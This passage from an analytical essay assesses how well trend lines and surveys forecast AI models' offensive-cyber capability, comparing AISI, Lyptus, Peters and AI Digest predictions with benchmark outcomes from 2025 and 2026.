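| Miss if the two-hour model dates from July | 0.9 doublings (4 months) | 1.7 doublings (14 months) |

These misses may be understated, because AISI's method for that estimate lowers the horizons of models that solve nearly every task. Even so, the eight-month line clearly failed as a forecast for 2026. It is less clear that the 4.7-month line failed. Its interval for April, worked out above, runs from about 14 minutes to just under two hours, so a two-hour horizon is near the upper edge.

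Epoch AI's cyber index shows a similar pattern. It puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (90% interval: one to five months), so both models were above the trend even after allowing for error. Epoch AI notes that much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two benchmarks of exploit writing, AISI's cyber ranges and a set of Ethereum smart contracts that thieves had robbed. The index includes AISI's results, so it isn't a fully independent check.

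### One jump or a faster trend

In May, AISI wrote that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI had already said it thought Mythos Preview's hacking skills were a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That gives some reason to doubt that the break was isolated, and a second company reaching similar results within weeks fits the explanation. But broad gains can also arrive in one large step, so the two models could still be an isolated break.

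Later models can help show whether there was a single jump or the trend has become faster. After a single jump, they should improve at the old pace, so their lead over the old trend line, measured in months, should stay about the same. If the trend has become faster, the lead should keep growing.

The results for Claude Mythos 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, were more consistent with a single jump. Anthropic described the model as only modestly better at hacking than its predecessor, and its success rate on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, was only 7.5 percentage points higher. In July, AISI still described the April results as among the largest jumps it had seen.

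By contrast, the autumn results suggest faster growth than the line with a 4.7-month doubling time. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges built on real systems, the model solved 86 (38%). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%). On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, that increase is worth about two doublings. The line rises by only half a doubling in the roughly ten weeks between METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra's release in September.

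That conversion is rough, and the slope could be quite different, because FrontierCyber groups its challenges by predicted difficulty rather than measured human time. OpenAI also worked with Irregular on the evaluation. But the Astra models' success on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, also points to a large advance.

Two large advances within six months, from different companies, make it unlikely that the progress was a single isolated jump. They can't be used to calculate a new doubling time, because neither autumn result is a time horizon. Progress could also be coming in irregular steps. A line fitted just after a step would then be too steep for the following months.

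### Whether AISI's fit was a forecast

AISI says its exponential fit is not a prediction, but news outlets treated it as one. Help Net Security reported AISI's findings accurately but called the earlier fits "projections" in its headline, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, The Decoder captioned AISI's chart with the claim that capabilities were growing "far faster than predicted".

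AISI's doubling time described past models, so later models can't make it wrong, and AISI stated its reservations clearly. Counting the April models as an error by AISI would therefore be unfair. Some of the criticism is still valid, because AISI opened its May post with the news that recent models had exceeded its previous trends, which is only news if those trends had set an expectation.

To judge how surprising a new model's result is, readers need to know how far models usually fall from the earlier trend line. AISI drew uncertainty bands around each model's horizon but gave no range for where the next model should land. Adding one would turn the description into a forecast that could prove wrong, which may be why AISI avoids it. Governments that use the trend to prepare will make the forecast themselves, probably with less knowledge of the data than AISI has.

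### Peters's line

Peters estimated a six-minute horizon eight months before Lyptus's result for February 2026. At his rate of one doubling every five months, the horizon would have reached 18 minutes by that date. Lyptus measured 3.2 hours for the best model. Taken at face value, these figures put Peters's forecast 3.4 doublings too low, which is 17 months of progress at his rate.

Most of this error comes from the change in measuring scale. Extending Lyptus's recent trend back to June 2025 gives about 72 minutes, 3.6 doublings above Peters's six minutes. Progress over the following eight months accounts for only 1.4 doublings, slightly less than the 1.6 that Peters's line predicted.

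This split is approximate because the newest models in the Lyptus study were above its trend line. If they were half a doubling above it, the line gives about 51 minutes for June 2025. In that case, progress was 1.9 doublings and Peters's rate was slightly too slow. The check is partly circular, since the February models helped to determine the slope we used to extrapolate backwards.

Lyptus's public dataset allows a better estimate. Both studies include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so dividing each model's horizon in the Lyptus study by its horizon in Peters's gives the change of scale. Any growth that remains after correcting for that change is progress.

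Comparing the shared models would not separate the effects of Lyptus's larger token budget and longer task times on the change of scale. Running o3 on the same tasks under both studies' limits would distinguish them. Lyptus's rerun of GPT-5.3 Codex suggests that the larger budget could account for a doubling or more, though that model probably makes better use of extra tokens than o3 does.

Tests that don't use human times confirm that models improved quickly in those months. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on hard tasks rose from near zero until mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Earlier models could not solve some of these tasks under Irregular's test conditions. The size of the rise is weak evidence about the doubling time, because success on tasks that models have always failed can only go up, and because the set-ups varied.

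In an update on the project, Peters argued that horizon charts are valuable mainly because policymakers can understand them. His doubling time was reasonably accurate, but the six-minute horizon, the weakest part of his result, would have led a policymaker to think models were far less capable than Lyptus's scale suggests.

### Lyptus's line

When Lyptus published its trends, the two newest frontier models in its data were already above both lines. This is less informative than a missed forecast because Lyptus had used both models to fit the lines. Including them pulled the end of each line upwards, so lines fitted only to the earlier models would probably have been further below them. Refitting the lines without the two models and comparing the predictions with their results would be a proper one-step-ahead test.

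Starting from 3.2 hours in February, the trend with a 5.7-month doubling time gives a forecast of about 7.5 hours in September 2026 and 10.8 hours in December. The trend with a 9.8-month doubling time gives 5.3 and 6.5 hours for the same months.

Results on Lyptus's tasks have not kept up with new models. In June, Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter on benchmark scores still listed Claude Opus 4.6 first on Lyptus's run of InterCode-CTF and GPT-5.3 Codex first on NL2Bash. Both had scored 100%, and each list had only three models. Since new models can't beat a perfect score, their progress would have to be measured on the study's harder tasks.

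Even a full set of new results might not show which of the two trends is right, because by September the faster one predicts a horizon longer than the suite's longest tasks. If Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on Epoch AI's index carried over to Lyptus's scale, the model's horizon would be between nine and ten hours, which the suite couldn't measure reliably. Lyptus's faster line would then be too low for April 2026, as both of AISI's were, but this is an inference from a different set of tests.

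### Forecasts by judgement

People also forecast hacking ability without fitting a curve. The clearest record is a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication about AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, in which 421 respondents predicted the best score on each of several benchmarks at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so only some respondents could take it into account.

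Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists the results. A score of 1 on RE-Bench corresponds to a human expert baseline.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
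| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

The largest forecast error in percentage points was on Cybench. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, the forecast rise corresponds to 1.9 doublings of the horizon and the actual rise to 3.6. Some respondents thought the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate its existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores, because such scores would attract scrutiny.

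A trend line wouldn't have done much better than the median forecast of 62%, which was too low. Starting from 35%, a year of progress at AISI's eight-month rate gives 57% and a year at its 4.7-month rate gives 71%, both of which are also too low.

The outcome may slightly overstate the models' performance. It matches the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Peters notes that Anthropic used a subset of the tasks. If Anthropic had left out three of the 40 tasks and the model would have failed all three, its score on the full set would be 76%, which is still well above the forecast.

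Respondents also gave a probability that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium during 2025. The median was 60%, and OpenAI did raise it. The Brier score is one way to grade such a forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

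The cyber forecast scores 0.16. The median forecasts for all three risk questions with a clear outcome average 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. This is mainly because respondents gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised that rating too.

When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 produced similar results on AISI's tests within weeks.

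GPT-5.5 may not have matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that some comparisons used an early checkpoint, and that many benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. On newer and harder benchmarks, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at writing exploits.

The forecast still looks too slow if we accept Epoch AI's view. GPT-5.5 was about four months behind Mythos Preview on the index, so at the trend's usual pace OpenAI would have caught up by late August, before Anthropic's range began in October. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was also ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, though that is only one test.

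AISI staff wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. They were among the best-informed people on what models could do in a cyber range, so inside knowledge does little to prevent such underestimates.

### Whether the misses share a direction

All the hacking forecasts with a known outcome were too low or too slow, except Peters's, where the direction of the error is unclear. But there are fewer separate misses than it seems, so they are weak grounds for concluding that forecasters always underestimate AI hacking or for adding a few months of progress to every trend. AISI's two lines share most of their data, and the same two models exceeded both. Anthropic's forecast also concerns GPT-5.5.

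Three events account for the misses: the rise in Cybench scores during 2025, the jump of April 2026, and the Astra models' success on Zero Energy. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, three independent misses would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time, so these misses are only weak evidence of a bias.

Some forecasts in other areas of AI have been too high. The survey respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, though the partner organisation behind AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judged the group's benchmark forecasts about right overall. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who placed third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

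METR's software trends show how much the choice of trend line can affect whether a forecast turns out too high or too low. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. A year later it reported that the best models had a horizon of about a working week. The table projects forward from Opus 4.5 using the three doubling times METR published in January 2026. It gives a range because the best models may date from any time between September and November.

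| Doubling time | Models used for the fit | Forecast for September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 13 to 18 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 22 to 33 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 46 to 83 hours |

The outcome of about 40 hours is above the forecasts from the two longer trends and below the forecast from the shortest one. A reporter could accurately write that AI had exceeded METR's trend or fallen short of it, depending on which of these trends they used.

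Selective attention can make underestimates seem more common than they are. Suppose ten groups publish unbiased trend lines whose errors have a standard deviation of one doubling. The largest underestimate will average about 1.5 doublings. If journalists write mainly about that one, readers will see a large underestimate every time, even though half of the lines were too high.

The choice of models can have the same effect. AISI fits its trend to the most capable models at each date, which excludes weaker releases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, for example, both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, and a trend fitted to record-holders would exclude them. This is correct for a trend that describes the frontier, but it becomes misleading when someone counts a new model from any large developer as a surprise if it lands above the line and ignores the models that land below.

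Hacking forecasts can also be too low because the fitted line averages in slower early years, as AISI's eight-month line probably did. Its forecasts will then keep falling further below the results until enough new models have come out to change its slope. If that is the main cause, the right correction is to fit the line from a later start date. Adding a fixed number of months to every forecast would overshoot as soon as progress returned to a steady pace.

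Writing down a fixed list of forecasts before the results are known avoids selective attention, because misses in both directions stay on the record. The AI Digest survey does this, and its organisers have repeated it for 2026. The groups that publish hacking horizons could do the same by stating, with each new trend, the horizon they expect the best model to have in six months and the range that would not surprise them.
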